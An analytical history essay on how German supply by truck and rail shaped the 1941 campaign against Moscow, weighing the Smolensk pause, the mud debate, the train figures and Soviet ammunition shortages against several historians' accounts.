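By then truck capacity was the main obstacle. Each army normally had enough transport to move 2,500 to 3,000 tonnes a day, but in mid-December the Second Panzer Army could move no more than 360. If it had 150,000 men and each set of winter clothing weighed 10 kg, the whole issue would have weighed 1,500 tonnes. Its trucks could normally have delivered that in little more than half a day. In December it would have taken them more than four days, with no room for shells or food.

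The shortage of transport is enough to explain the delay in supplying winter clothing. Megargee writes that while the army prepared its attack on Moscow, it brought up fuel and ammunition instead of what the troops would need for the winter. Goralski and Freeburg blame Hitler, who they say held back heavy clothing in the autumn because he feared it would lead soldiers to conclude that the war would last into the winter. He may have done so, but German generals had good reason after the war to blame him for the missing coats.

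At the end of December the Nazi party collected furs and woollens from German civilians. The army high command insisted that the troops at the front had adequate clothing, and it stored the furs for replacements who would go out later in the winter.

### Sharing out the trains

Together, the army's main needs were greater than the railways could meet even in September, their best month of the campaign.

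| Cargo | Trains a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 30 | Halder's figure for late September |
| Ammunition | 23 | Use in the first half of August |
| Soldiers' food | 8 | Three million men at 1.1 kg each |
| Fodder | 12 | 625,000 horses at 9 kg each |
| Total | 73 | |
| Average arrivals | 59 | Halder's figure for 11 September |

The total is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different weeks and by September the army had fewer men and horses than at the start, but it shows how much the army depended on the food it seized. Without food and fodder, the total falls to 53 trains a day, which leaves six for spare parts, medical supplies, replacement weapons, building materials and clothing. If the army had fed its men and horses from Germany, it would have lost 14 trains of fuel or ammunition a day, even if it sent no spare parts or clothing.

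A single train could carry winter clothing for about 45,000 men at 10 kg each, or perhaps half as many if the wagons filled up before they reached their weight limit. A trainload of fuel could keep the army's roughly 20,000 long-distance trucks running for almost five hours, and a trainload of ammunition could supply the whole front for about an hour at the August rate.

By this measure, clothing for a million men would have taken between 22 and 45 trains. Army Group Centre was receiving about 29 trains a day in September, so bringing up the clothing would have displaced a day or so of other supplies. That was little to give up for troops about to spend the winter in the open, but the army was stockpiling for the offensive of 2 October and was short of fuel. Losing even a day's supplies would have delayed or weakened the attack, and the autumn mud was only weeks away. If the offensive had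 ended the war, most of the men would not have needed winter clothing at the front.

By late November, Army Group Centre was getting 31 trains a day, two more than in September, but six or seven of them were unloading further back than Smolensk and Gomel. On 3 December Halder noted the army's plan for the 122 trains a day it would run in the east from the middle of the month. The quartermaster general would get 67, presumably to build up supplies for the winter, and 13 would move troops, leaving 42 to supply the army groups, 17 fewer than had arrived each day in September. Two days later the Soviet counteroffensive began, and the armies needed more fuel and ammunition again.

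## The halt around Smolensk in August and September

Army Group Centre took Smolensk on 16 July and did not attack towards Moscow again until 2 October. In those eleven weeks it closed the pocket near the city, held its line against heavy Soviet attacks, repaired its tanks, brought its railhead forward and sent much of its armour to Kiev. Historians still argue over whether it could have gone on to Moscow in August. Judging by the supply figures, it could have supplied an advance by about 17 divisions then, fewer than a quarter of the number that attacked in October. By the same figures, it could have supplied an advance by the whole army group only from about the beginning of September, and only if the roads were good.

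### The pocket and the Yelnya salient

According to Maye (1996), in *Winning Battles and Losing the War*, the infantry armies were still about 160 km to the west when the panzer groups enveloped Smolensk, and the pocket lasted until 5 August. *The Blitzkrieg* recounts that the Soviet command took twenty divisions from its reserve armies to attack the German pincers from outside. Maye calculates that the army group's advance slowed from 30 km a day to 7.

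The hardest fighting took place at Yelnya, south-east of Smolensk. General Heinz Guderian, who commanded the Second Panzer Group, had taken the town on 20 July because the high ground there would make a good starting point for an attack on Moscow. But Soviet forces surrounded it on three sides, and it was about 440 km from the nearest German supply dumps. On 30 July the two divisions holding the salient repelled thirteen attacks. On 3 August Guderian sent in his last reserve, the company that guarded his own headquarters.

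Infantry then took over, and by 8 August all of Guderian's fast divisions were out of the line and refitting. Soviet attacks soon resumed at Yelnya and further north, and lasted into September. Some German divisions held 30 km of front with a single line of trenches. One lost nearly 2,000 men in just over two weeks. The Germans abandoned Yelnya on 5 September.

These battles used up much of the supplies that the pause should have saved. *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, a 2019 online discussion, lists the ammunition that reached the eastern front each month. The August total of 118,855 tons, or about 3,800 a day, was the highest between June and November. Halder's count of the trainloads used in the first half of August implies that the armies were firing about twice that much. The ammunition trains may have been lighter than his fuel trains, or the armies may have been using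 up old stocks. In either case, the armies could have put little ammunition into depots for the next advance.

### Hitler turns the panzers south

The marching troops did not know why they had stopped. At the end of July, Heinrich Haape, the infantry doctor, estimated that his division was 290 km from Moscow and could get there in two weeks. According to World War II Today, the order to halt made no sense even to the youngest recruit.

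Hitler had already begun to change the plan. In Directive 33 of 19 July, Directive 34 of 30 July and their supplements, he put Leningrad and Ukraine ahead of Moscow and ordered Army Group Centre to give up armour to both neighbouring army groups. Stahel's *Kiev 1941* describes a standoff between Hitler and the generals that paralysed the German command from the third week of July until 23 August. Guderian flew to see Hitler that day and failed to change his mind.

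The generals wanted to destroy the Soviet reserves in front of Moscow. Hitler, who called Moscow "only a geographical term", wanted Ukraine's grain and industry and the oil further south. Stahel judges that his reasons were economic first and military second. The military case was that Army Group Centre had advanced much further than its neighbours, and another drive east would have lengthened both its open flanks. The main Soviet army group in Ukraine, which had 677,000 men at the start of the battle of Kiev, stood south of any advance on Moscow.

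Nobody could have counted on such a large victory at Kiev. Guderian had to drive south with a long flank exposed to the Soviet front on his left. The Soviet general Zhukov had seen the danger by late July and proposed giving up Kiev, but Stalin removed him as chief of the General Staff. On 19 August Stalin accepted that Zhukov had been right about where the Germans would strike, but still ordered his armies to hold the city. On 11 September, five days before the German spearheads met, he refused another request to withdraw. Stahel considers Stalin's obstinacy the most important cause of the German success.

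### The review of 15 July

The historian Stolfi makes the best-known case that the Germans could have taken Moscow in August. He relies largely on a review by Wagner, the army's quartermaster general. The discussion page *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)* quotes Stolfi's account of the review at length.

By 15 July the main railhead was at Minsk and nearby Molodechno, where the army's transport chief guaranteed 14 trains a day carrying a total of 6,300 tons of supplies. Army Group Centre had 45,450 tons of truck capacity, or about 30,700 after deducting a third for trucks under repair. Wagner judged from these figures that four panzer, three motorised and ten infantry divisions could attack Moscow while the rest of the army group stayed around Smolensk.

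Both totals may be optimistic. The truck capacity is three quarters of what the Germans had planned for all three army groups, so either Army Group Centre had far more than an equal share or the review included other columns. The rail tonnage is exactly 14 times the standard trainload of 450 tonnes, which suggests it was a planning figure. Halder's fuel trains carried about 335 tonnes each.

Even so, the planners' own assumptions support Wagner's conclusion. At an average of 240 tonnes a day each, 17 divisions needed 4,080 tonnes a day. On 15 August Field Marshal von Bock spoke of having forty divisions at the front. The table gives the truck capacity needed to supply 17 or 40 divisions just outside Moscow, if each truck covered the planned 150 loaded km a day.

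| Railhead | Distance to Moscow | 17 divisions (tonnes) | 40 divisions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsk | 700 km | 19,000 | 44,800 |
| Orsha | 520 km | 14,100 | 33,300 |
| Smolensk | 400 km | 10,900 | 25,600 |

With 30,700 tonnes available, the trucks could have supplied Wagner's 17 divisions from Minsk, but not the whole army group. One contributor to the discussion accuses the historian David Glantz of using a report of 13 July to argue that the Germans could get no further than Smolensk, and of ignoring Wagner's review two days later. But the two findings are compatible if the report covered the army group and the review covered fewer than half its divisions.

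The advance would have left the divisions behind it short of supplies while they had to hold off the Soviet attacks around Smolensk. The attacking force would have taken 4,080 of the daily 6,300 tonnes, leaving 2,220 for some 23 divisions. Each would have received less than 100 tonnes a day, about two fifths of its normal needs.

The result also depends on the roads. If the trucks had covered only half the planned distance, as Soviet trucks did in 1942, every truck capacity in the table would double. Supplying seventeen divisions from Minsk would then require 38,000 tonnes of truck capacity, more than the army group had. Supplying them from Orsha would require 28,000 tonnes, which the army group could barely have provided.

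### Enough for the whole army group?

Stolfi goes further than Wagner and argues that by 13 August about 24 trains a day would have been arriving, with railheads at Orsha and Smolensk, and the army group could have attacked Moscow with its entire strength. Wagner's review does not support this, and Stolfi relies instead on the improvement in the railways after the review.

The railways did improve, but probably later than Stolfi assumes. In August the army group was still working out how to reach its target of 24 trains a day. Weapons and Warfare describes bottlenecks on its railways where the gauge changed. Halder's average of 29 trains a day dates from 11 September, and the first map that shows German-gauge trains unloading at Smolensk is from 28 August.

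A few trains a day made a great difference to how much the army group could store. By the planners' average, forty divisions used 9,600 tonnes a day. Even if every train carried its full 450 tonnes, the 14 trains a day of mid-July would have fallen well short of that, and the depots would have lost stock. Twenty-four full trains a day would have left a surplus of 1,200 tonnes, enough to build up less than three days' supplies in three weeks. At the September rate of 29 full trains a day, the surplus would have been 3,450 tonnes, enough to build up more than seven days' supplies in the same time. With lighter trains, even September's deliveries would barely have covered daily use, though the departure of Guderian's tanks for Kiev left fewer troops to supply in the centre.

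This fits Davie's argument in *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* that supplies were insufficient to carry the army group to Moscow, despite a pause of more than a month. Davie gives no figures for the stocks and relies on Halder's note of 3 August that the railway engineers could not build lines both quickly and strongly. The note explains why the depots filled slowly, but not how full they were by the end of August.

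Van Creveld reached a similar conclusion in his 1977 book. He estimated that at the end of August the Germans could have supplied at most 14 to 17 divisions in an advance on Moscow, and he doubted that these could have taken the city. His estimate is close to Wagner's. He and Stolfi differ mainly over what such a force could have achieved and whether the rest of the army group could have followed.

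Another contributor to *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)* quotes a warning from the army high command's supply branch about an advance from Smolensk to Moscow. If the fighting was as intense as in the summer, the supply system could meet a little over half of Army Group Centre's needs for two weeks. After that it would collapse and meet only 10 to 20 per cent. The contributor gives no date for the warning, so it is weaker evidence than the review. Haape expected the march to take about two weeks, so the troops would have reached Moscow just as the supply system collapsed, with the battle for the city still to come.

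On these figures, the army group could not have attacked in full strength much before the beginning of September. If so, the turn to Kiev delayed the offensive by about a month, rather than the seven weeks between Stolfi's date of 13 August and the actual attack. The delay still mattered a great deal because it used up the last dry month.

### Seventeen divisions in front of Moscow

The case for continuing the advance in August is strongest in its account of the Soviet side in July. R. D. Hooker's *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a 1999 article in the US Army War College's journal, quotes a report of 16 July in which Marshal Timoshenko, who commanded the Soviet forces in the centre, told Stalin that he had no trained forces of adequate strength on the road from Vyazma to Moscow, and no tanks. Hooker argues that with six more weeks of dry roads the Germans could have routed what was left,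 and that losing Moscow, the centre of the railway network, would have left the Soviets unable to defend anything west of the Volga.

But the Soviet command was already filling the gap. In mid-July it set up four reserve armies on a line from Staraya Russa to Bryansk and another three on either side of Mozhaysk, about 100 km west of Moscow. Stolfi cites German intelligence estimates that the Soviet forces facing Army Group Centre in early August had half its strength. But the same intelligence service had missed nearly half the Red Army's divisions before the invasion, as Halder admitted on 11 August. A critic in the online discussion objects that Stolfi measures German supplies without considering what the defenders had.

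Wagner's force would also have been spread very thinly. An advance of 400 km from Smolensk would have created 800 km of flank, counting both sides. If all 17 divisions had only guarded it, each would have held 47 km, one and a half times as much as the overstretched divisions at Yelnya. The divisions left around Smolensk could have covered part of the flank, and the panzer groups had advanced with open flanks before. But in October the Germans attacked Soviet forces of about 1.25 million men with more than 75 divisions and still did not reach Moscow.

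Stolfi's estimate of German tank strength is higher than the commanders' own estimates at the time. *German Casualties and Tank Losses*, another chapter of Stolfi's book, puts 1,157 of Army Group Centre's original 1,780 tanks, or 65 per cent, in running order by 13 August. On 4 August Guderian expected to have 50 per cent for the next offensive, and General Hoth of the Third Panzer Group expected 60 per cent. Stolfi argues that they would have repaired more tanks if they had known by the end of July that they were going to Moscow. The difference is fewer than 200 tanks, which matters less than how many would have survived the journey to Moscow.

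If the four panzer divisions in Wagner's force had started the war with 164 tanks each, Stolfi's average, and 55 per cent were still usable after some 700 km, they would have had about 360 left. At the same proportional rate of loss, about 255 would have been running after another 400 km. The Germans could have moved tanks in from other divisions, but only by weakening the line at Smolensk.

Estimates of the losses in men differ even more. Stolfi counts 179,500 German casualties by 2 August, well below the 275,000 that the army had expected by the end of that month and had replacements for. But Stahel puts the dead alone at 25,000 in June and 63,000 in July. If both were right, almost half of all casualties would have been deaths. In Stolfi's figures for the first twelve days, the killed and missing together made up less than a third of casualties, so the returns he uses probably missed many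 of the dead.

Stolfi also points out that Guderian's divisions still had 80 per cent of their men on 23 August. The next day Halder rated the infantry divisions at 60 per cent of full fighting power and the panzer divisions at 50 per cent. The two measures are compatible because losses fall mostly on a division's riflemen and tanks, rather than on the clerks, drivers and bakers who also count towards its manpower.

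### Stahel's date for the culminating point

Stahel concludes from these losses that the German offensive had failed by mid-August, before the great victories at Kiev and Vyazma. He began with Clausewitz's idea of the culminating point and asked whether the failure could be dated earlier than the battle for Moscow. Most of his evidence comes from the war diaries of Army Group Centre, its two panzer groups, their five corps and their sixteen divisions. He uses the generals' memoirs sparingly because the generals wanted to look far-sighted or to blame Hitler.

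The German diaries are good sources for the condition of the panzer groups, on which the German plan depended. A German tank commander quoted in a HistoryNet review said his side was being "destroyed by winning". The reviewer finds this part of Stahel's argument the most convincing, and notes that he dates the turning point earlier than the standard accounts, which place it outside Moscow in late autumn. But culmination also depended on the state of the Red Army, and the German diaries cannot establish how close it was to collapse.

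Maye, who believes an earlier attack on Moscow could have won the war, holds that Army Group Centre had not reached its culminating point even at the end of September. It later encircled the Soviet armies at Vyazma and Bryansk, which an army without the strength to attack could not have done. The Soviet attacks of August and September also do not match what Clausewitz meant by a culminating point. The Germans lost Yelnya and many men, but their front did not break.

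But much of the strength for the October attack came from elsewhere. Army Group Centre received the Fourth Panzer Group's headquarters, and panzer corps from both neighbouring army groups, while Guderian's group had only 30 per cent of its tanks, by Maye's figures. The army group could attack again because the Germans had weakened the rest of the front. Maye's later date for the culmination therefore fits Army Group Centre, which could still win a large battle, while Stahel's fits the campaign as a whole, since by mid-August the Germans no longer had the strength to end Soviet resistance that year unless the Soviet command made further mistakes on the scale of Kiev.

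## The advance on Moscow, October to December

Operation Typhoon began on 2 October with enough fuel and ammunition for one large encirclement and little more. Panzer divisions ran short of fuel while the roads were still dry. By the end of the month, fuel shortages, bad roads and Soviet resistance had stopped Army Group Centre. In mid-November staff officers told Halder how weak their armies were, but the Germans attacked again once the ground had frozen. They were still about 20 km from Moscow when the Red Army, itself short of shells, counterattacked.

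### Stocks for one battle

Field Marshal von Bock had 78 divisions and 1,929,000 men, according to *The Blitzkrieg*, though the total included many auxiliaries. Cambridge University Press' *Into the Intro* (2013) describes this as the largest German field command of the war, because the bigger forces that invaded France and the Soviet Union were divided among three commanders.

Planners assumed that each division needed an average of 240 tonnes of supplies a day, so 78 divisions needed some 18,700 tonnes, but the 29 trains a day of early September could bring 13,050 at most. The offensive would have to draw on stocks, which were small.

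Radey and Sharp's *В грязи ли дело?* (2020), the Russian translation of their 2015 article *Was It the Mud?*, draws on the war diaries of the army group and ten of its subordinate formations. It quotes a report of 13 September in which Field Marshal von Kluge's Fourth Army said that the railways were covering only current consumption and that it was living from hand to mouth, above all for fuel. The army had set aside some fuel and ammunition by cutting food deliveries and leaving the troops to feed themselves from the countryside. On 26 September Kluge warned his generals that the ammunition would last only if the guns fired at real targets. He also told them that, according to the German Army's commander in chief, nobody would get replacement equipment before the spring.

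Hitler's directive for the offensive mentioned an advance on Moscow only vaguely, and Bock's order did not go beyond Vyazma. The stocks were enough for an advance to about Vyazma.

### Fuel runs out in dry weather

The weather was clear until 5 October, but on the 4th the Third Panzer Group had almost no fuel left. Its commanders turned down an offer of fuel from the air force. They then had to ask for it when their own convoy got stuck on the road, and the group lost a day. A corps of the Fourth Panzer Group, which included two fresh panzer divisions, reported on the 5th that lack of fuel was a constant problem.

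The two panzer groups met at Vyazma on 7 October. One of the Third Panzer Group's two corps then stopped because it had no fuel. On 11 October the group's commander, General Reinhardt, ordered both corps to park most of their vehicles and make camp until more fuel arrived, keeping only a brigade or a reinforced regiment of each division in action. The next day the other corps reported that its fuel trucks would need eight to ten days to return to its divisions.

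That corps was heading for Kalinin, about 330 km from Smolensk in a straight line. At the 300 km a day the planners had assumed, a truck could have made the round trip in just over two days. Taking eight to ten days instead cuts a fleet's deliveries by about three quarters, even if no truck breaks down.

The corps took Kalinin on 14 October, along with a good airfield. But a panzer division needed 220 cubic metres of petrol to move 60 km, and transport aircraft could bring only 20 to 50 cubic metres a day in good flying weather. The panzer group was getting at most 200 cubic metres a day, about half a trainload, which barely met its daily needs. To push on to the north and north-west as ordered, it needed several thousand cubic metres. Reinhardt explained on 17 October that the group had received its stocks for the attack on Vyazma, and that nobody could now bring up large amounts of fuel.

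Ammunition was also short. According to a diary entry, the air force could not fly shells to Kalinin on 18 October because a consignment packed for air transport had not reached Smolensk from Warsaw. Radey and Sharp conclude that the army group had run out of ammunition after sixteen days. The entry does not prove this, since Smolensk may have held other shells not packed for air transport, but it does suggest that the forward depots had little to spare.

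The encirclements also delayed the Germans and caused them losses. For almost two weeks the trapped troops blocked road junctions that the Germans needed for their advance. Between 2 and 16 October the 7th Panzer Division lost 900 men, 700 of them while holding the encirclement, and one of its rifle companies lost 105 of its 140 men. The Germans cleared the Vyazma pocket by 14 October and the last of the Bryansk pockets about a week later. They counted 663,000 prisoners from Vyazma and about 100,000 from Bryansk. Soviet records list 514,338 permanent losses for the whole defence of Moscow up to 5 December, so at least one of the counts must be badly wrong.

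### The distance from the railhead

At the start of the offensive, the front was only about 50 km beyond the railhead at Smolensk. The table gives the approximate road distance at later stages and how much the army group's long-distance trucks could have delivered each day with their mid-July working capacity of 30,700 tonnes.

| Stage | Distance from Smolensk | Tonnes a day at the planned speed | Tonnes a day at half speed |
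|---|---|---|---|
| Vyazma, 7 October | 170 km | 27,100 | 13,500 |
| Mozhaysk, 18 October | 300 km | 15,400 | 7,700 |
| 55 km from Moscow, end of October | 345 km | 13,300 | 6,700 |
| 20 km from Moscow, end of November | 380 km | 12,100 | 6,100 |

On good roads, the trucks could have carried nearly everything that 29 trains a day brought to Smolensk, however far the front moved, but at half speed they could have carried that much only as far as Vyazma. The real fleet was probably smaller than the one assumed here, after three more months of breakdowns and the transfer of 5,000 tonnes of capacity to Army Group South.

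The railway eventually moved forward. *The Counteroffensive* mentions two trains colliding at Vyazma in December, so trains were running that far. If they could unload there, the trucks' journey to the front outside Moscow was down to a little over 200 km. On the southern wing, Guderian's Second Panzer Army (the former Second Panzer Group) depended on a single railhead at Orel, about 170 km from Tula in a straight line. The Second Army depended on Kursk, about 185 km from Yelets.

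### Was it the mud?

German generals blamed the halt in October on mud, and most Western historians have agreed. *The Blitzkrieg* argues this strongly. Snow fell on the night of 6 October, and rain, thaw and traffic then turned the roads into deepening mud. By the third week of October, the leading panzer divisions were strung out over 40 to 50 km, and the infantry was sometimes overtaking the tanks. When the Fourth Panzer Group passed Mozhaysk, it would have been less than two days from Moscow at its early October speed.

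Radey and Sharp tested this by tabulating what German staffs wrote about the weather and the roads on each of the 46 days from 1 October to 15 November.

| Sector | Days without rain or snow | Roads normal | Bad | Very bad | Impassable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (Kalinin) | 27 | 28 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Centre (Mozhaysk) | 19 | 14 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| South (Orel, Tula) | 18 | 10 | 9 | 21 | 6 |

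The entries are subjective. Two headquarters 20 km apart regularly disagreed about the weather, and "normal" means only that nobody complained. The northern row also adds up to one day too many. Some roads that the Germans called bottomless were still passable. On 23 October a reconnaissance battalion and a motorcycle battalion of the 7th Panzer Division used such roads to reach their new positions, though neither had any tracked vehicles. Radey and Sharp also cite the German historian Klaus Reinhardt, who found that October and November 1941 had less rain and snow than usual and that the muddy season was shorter and milder than in earlier years.

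Their figures support their argument best in the north, where roads were normal on most days but the panzer divisions had to stop because they lacked fuel. On the direct route to Moscow, the roads were bad or worse on 32 of 46 days, and in the south they were that bad on 36. Mud was a serious obstacle in both of these sectors, even if it was no worse than in other years.

The roads would have been a problem in any weather. Only two paved roads led from the German lines towards Moscow when the offensive began. On 5 October, in dry weather, Bock found four or five columns standing side by side on the road from Roslavl. A week later the Ninth Army and the Third Panzer Group had to take turns on their roads, with marching and horse-drawn units moving from six in the evening until five in the morning and motor vehicles during the day. Soviet demolitions made the roads worse. On 19 October Bock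 noted 33 breaks in the road through Bryansk, 11 of them at large bridges. He drove along the main highway the next day and concluded that the main problem was deep mud on the detours around blown bridges.

When General Zhukov took over the defence west of Moscow on 10 October, he had only between 60,000 and 90,000 men. But woods, marsh and mud kept the Germans on the roads, where a small force could hold up a large one. Two battalions of officer cadets, with some other units, blocked the road from Roslavl for two weeks. Near Mozhaysk, a full-strength division from the Far East fought the SS division Reich and the 10th Panzer Division. By 20 October the SS division had broken up one of its three infantry regiments to fill the other two, which were then down to 800 and 400 men. The 10th Panzer Division had lost a third of its tanks. Around Kalinin, attacks by three Soviet armies reduced the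 1st Panzer Division and the 36th Motorised Division to weak regimental groups.

Radey and Sharp point out that mud can wear out trucks and waste fuel, but it cannot cause casualties on this scale. They rank fuel and Soviet resistance as the two main causes of the halt. The effects of fuel and mud are hard to separate completely, because when a fuel truck takes ten days to make a round trip, the roads are partly to blame. But the fuel shortage began before the rain, and Reinhardt's remark about the stocks for Vyazma suggests that it would have stopped his group in a dry October too.

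Zhukov's assessment of 1 November also supports their ranking. He reported that the Germans had suffered heavy losses and gone on the defensive, and that they would need at least half a month to bring up reserves, food, ammunition and tanks, but he did not mention the roads. The Germans attacked exactly two weeks later.

### The train figures

Published figures for German supply trains in these months range from 16 to 300 a day. Most come from Halder's diary, where he noted the reports of Wagner, the quartermaster general. Halder's figures seem sound for the late summer. For Army Group Centre, he gives 22.7 trains a day for 6 to 15 August, compared with 22.9 in the supply records, and 29 a day for the first nine days of September, compared with 32.7.

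Stahel gives a figure of 16 trains a day for Army Group Centre in early November, when it needed at least 32, and the diary has almost the same numbers. Sixteen full trains would have brought 7,200 tonnes, or about 92 tonnes for each of 78 divisions.

The average of 31 trains a day in Halder's entry of 29 November includes some that stopped short of Smolensk and Gomel, so 24 or 25 a day reached the main bases there. The figures for early and late November cover different weeks, so both can be right. Traffic rose by about half during the month if the early figure of 16 includes only trains that reached the main bases, and nearly doubled if it includes all arrivals. Either way, the army group was better supplied by rail during its last attack than during the pause before it.

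Halder's planned total of 122 trains covered the whole eastern front in the second half of December and included troop movements. The CIA article assumes that the 67 trains set aside for the quartermaster general were for winter needs. That is partly a guess, since he supplied the armies and some of those trains probably carried their ordinary fuel, food and ammunition.

The least reliable claim is that the army in the east needed 300 trains a day in December and received 45. The figure of 300 comes from Halder's diary, where he describes what he considered extravagant accusations and demands by Hermann Göring, the head of the air force. Stahel's *Retreat from Moscow* presents it as the eastern front's requirement. Three hundred standard trains would have carried 135,000 tonnes a day, more than four times what the planners had thought the whole army needed. The figure of 45 is Stahel's for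 January 1942, and a later retelling moved it to December.

### The meeting at Orsha

At the beginning of November, Army Group Centre was stationary on a front that Stahel (2015, *The idle Typhoon*) puts at about 800 km. On 7 November Hitler admitted to Brauchitsch that the army could not reach the Volga or the Caucasus oilfields that year. That day Halder sent the army groups and armies a paper with a map showing two lines. The further one ran through Gorkiy and Stalingrad to the oil town of Maykop. Even the nearer one, which he called the minimum, passed 260 km east of Moscow.

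Halder then travelled to Orsha to win the staffs over. On 13 November he met the chiefs of staff of the three army groups and of seven of the ten armies on his special train (Stahel, 2015, *The Orsha conference*). He told them that victory in 1941 was no longer "100 percent attainable", but that the Soviet Union had lost at least half its strength and the army must do it as much damage as possible before the end of the year.

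The chiefs of staff answered that their casualties now amounted to about one regiment from every division and that the panzer divisions had 35 per cent of their tanks. They reported that a third of the vehicles were worn out or beyond repair and only a third were fully serviceable. Five days later Halder put the share in good order at just 15 per cent, probably by a stricter standard. The Germans had captured 500 Soviet locomotives and 21,000 wagons, barely a tenth of what they needed, and every kilometre of advance strained the railways further.

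Army Group North had no divisions to spare for a drive east. The chief of staff of Army Group South warned that an advance to Maykop would put its only large armoured force out of action for most of the next year. Guderian's chief of staff told Halder that they were not in France and that it was not May. By the evening Halder had given up both of the lines he had wanted the armies to reach, but he still wanted the army groups to get what they could out of their troops until about mid-December.

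On 14 November, Halder discussed the truck shortage with Wagner, according to World War Two Daily's *November 14 1941 German Supply Network* (2019). The divisions now had only horse-drawn supply columns because the armies had pooled the trucks. The attack on Moscow began on 15 November.

The German command therefore had most of the evidence of culmination. Halder wanted to go on because he thought time favoured the Soviet Union. The army high command had known from the outset that it could not sustain the invasion force beyond the end of 1941, while the Soviet Union could rebuild its armies by the following summer. He argued that any damage the Germans failed to do now would leave their troops facing a stronger enemy in 1942. By Clausewitz's reasoning, only an imminent Soviet collapse could have justified using up the last of the army's superiority. Halder was proposing to do this even though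 he had just told his audience that he no longer expected a collapse that year.

Bock had a different reason for continuing the advance. He doubted how far he could get, but he remembered the Marne in 1914, where he believed the Germans had thrown away their chance by stopping. He could imagine nothing worse than spending the winter 55 km from Moscow while the Soviets controlled the city and its half-dozen railway lines. His chief of staff had little enthusiasm even for Halder's suggestion of waiting a fortnight to gather strength for a deeper attack. Bock and his intelligence staff also believed that the Red Army could not bring up significant new forces.

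The German generals' habits of thought also mattered. Radey and Sharp quote a post-war interview in which Halder said that the supply service must never obstruct the operational plan. This statement is more credible than most that the generals made after the war because it reflects badly on the speaker. In *The Battle for Moscow*, Stahel holds the generals chiefly responsible for the November attack, with Hitler giving only tacit approval, and attributes it partly to "National Socialist military thinking".

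### The last attack

Before the attack, Bock told Halder and the army commanders that he did not expect to have enough troops, supplies or tanks to get beyond the Moscow–Volga Canal in the north and the river Moskva in the south. *To Moscow* notes that he nevertheless let the armies' more ambitious orders stand, which left the Third Panzer Group unsure of its task.

The attack tests the explanation that mud stopped the German advance, because the ground was now hard and more trains were arriving. After two weeks the leading troops were still short of the city. Stahel describes frontal assaults that used the panzer divisions as battering rams. The German plan required surrounding Moscow, but the Germans never came close to doing so and did not have the strength for a single assault on the city itself.

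Frost had made the advance possible, but severe cold then wore down the men, horses and engines. The 6th Panzer Division recorded −20 °C on 13 November, before the attack had begun. On 7 December Halder noted that 1,100 horses a day were dying of the cold, which may be the source of the often repeated figure of 1,000 a day. One of Guderian's corps had 1,500 cases of frostbite that week, 350 of which required amputation. The army was already far below strength when the cold struck, so the cold probably hastened the halt more than it caused it.

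Historians disagree about how close the Germans came to taking Moscow. Richard Overy writes that the Soviets barely held the line. Stahel thinks that Moscow was never in serious danger, because the Soviet command kept five reserve armies out of the battle and would have released them sooner if the Germans had got further. His argument depends on those armies being ready in time. Early in November the Soviet command was also forming nine reserve armies along the Volga and further north, which suggests that it had at least considered that it might lose the capital. Still, Stahel's point about the reserves is strong, because the Germans had nothing comparable behind their own front.

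### Shells and railways on the Soviet side

The Red Army was short of ammunition throughout the battle. *Managing Shortage* (Davie, 2024) attributes this "shell crisis" to lost depots, factories being moved east and the rapid growth of the army. In 1940 Lev Mekhlis, the commissar for state control, had persuaded Stalin to move the strategic reserves from behind the Volga up to the border. Andrei Khrulev, the army's chief intendant, wanted to keep them in the interior, and Mekhlis accused him of "wrecking".

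The Red Army lost 25,000 wagonloads of ammunition, about 400,000 tonnes, or 30 per cent of its stocks. That was more than three times what the German armies in the east received in August, their best month for ammunition deliveries up to November. Davie dates the loss to the first week of the war in one passage and to the end of 1941 in another.

Soviet production could not fill the gap, because output of war material probably fell by 60 per cent or more in October, when the industries of Moscow and the Donets Basin shut down to move east. The artillery directorate calculated that it needed twenty times as many shells to meet demand. In late October the army limited how much ammunition its formations could fire, and only Stalin could approve more. Khrulev, who had taken charge of all army supply in August, later recalled that many commanders resisted the limits at first. The Soviets had to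 bring ammunition from the Far East for the battle of Moscow, and in January 1942 Zhukov's armies still did not have enough.

Soviet shortages came mainly from low stocks and production, whereas the Germans mainly had trouble moving supplies to the front. Moscow was the centre of the railway network, and Soviet troops could get off their trains close to the fighting. On 8 December German airmen reported fifty trains in each direction between Ryazan and Mikhaylov, on the southern side of the battle. That is a single day's count from the air, and many of the trains carried troops, but it is well above the 31 supply trains a day that had been reaching the whole of Army Group Centre.

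Davie puts the Red Army at 8.9 million men in December, of whom 4.6 million were with the field armies or in the high command's reserve. The army was growing and shells were limited, but the Soviets could send both men and shells where they mattered most.

### The counterblow

The counteroffensive caught the Germans without reserves, and with too little fuel to move the troops they had. When the 1st Panzer Division tried to block the Soviet advance on Klin, north-west of Moscow, on 7 December, the division was spread over 65 km of jammed and snowbound road, and its tanks were low on fuel. By then the Third Panzer Group had abandoned fifteen tanks and dozens of other vehicles, more than it would normally have lost in a week of heavy fighting. Many would not start, and others stopped when the grease froze in their bearings.

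Supplies were no longer reaching Orel, because only Soviet-built engines could keep up steam in the cold. The army group promised to fly fuel to Guderian on 8 December, then diverted the aircraft to the Third Panzer Group. A train of tank wagons reached the Fourth Panzer Group empty.

In the south, the Second Army held a 290 km front with seven divisions, or about 40 km each. Soviet cavalry broke through between two of these divisions near Yelets and within days had driven a wedge 80 km deep. Both divisions had run out of motor fuel, and aircraft could not supply them in the snow and rain. One had lost half its strength and the other more than half.

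Bock asked for replacements, but the army high command told him that the railways could not bring any before mid-January. He was already turning specialists into infantry. On 9 December he told Halder that the army group could not withstand a determined attack anywhere on its front. He had his armies plan a withdrawal of 95 to 145 km, though they had no prepared position to withdraw to, and building one would take weeks. The troops also had too few working vehicles and too little fuel to take their heavy equipment. When Brauchitsch came to Smolensk on 13 December, Bock told him that the army group could either stand and risk destruction or retreat and lose much of its equipment.

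## How far supply explains the failure

Supply largely determined where the German armies stopped in 1941 and how badly the Soviet counteroffensive hurt them. Supply alone cannot explain why Germany failed to win, because the Red Army kept replacing the armies it lost. More trucks or better railways might have brought the Germans to Moscow sooner or in greater strength, but only a Soviet collapse, which the German plan depended on, would have ended the war that year.

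### The rival explanations

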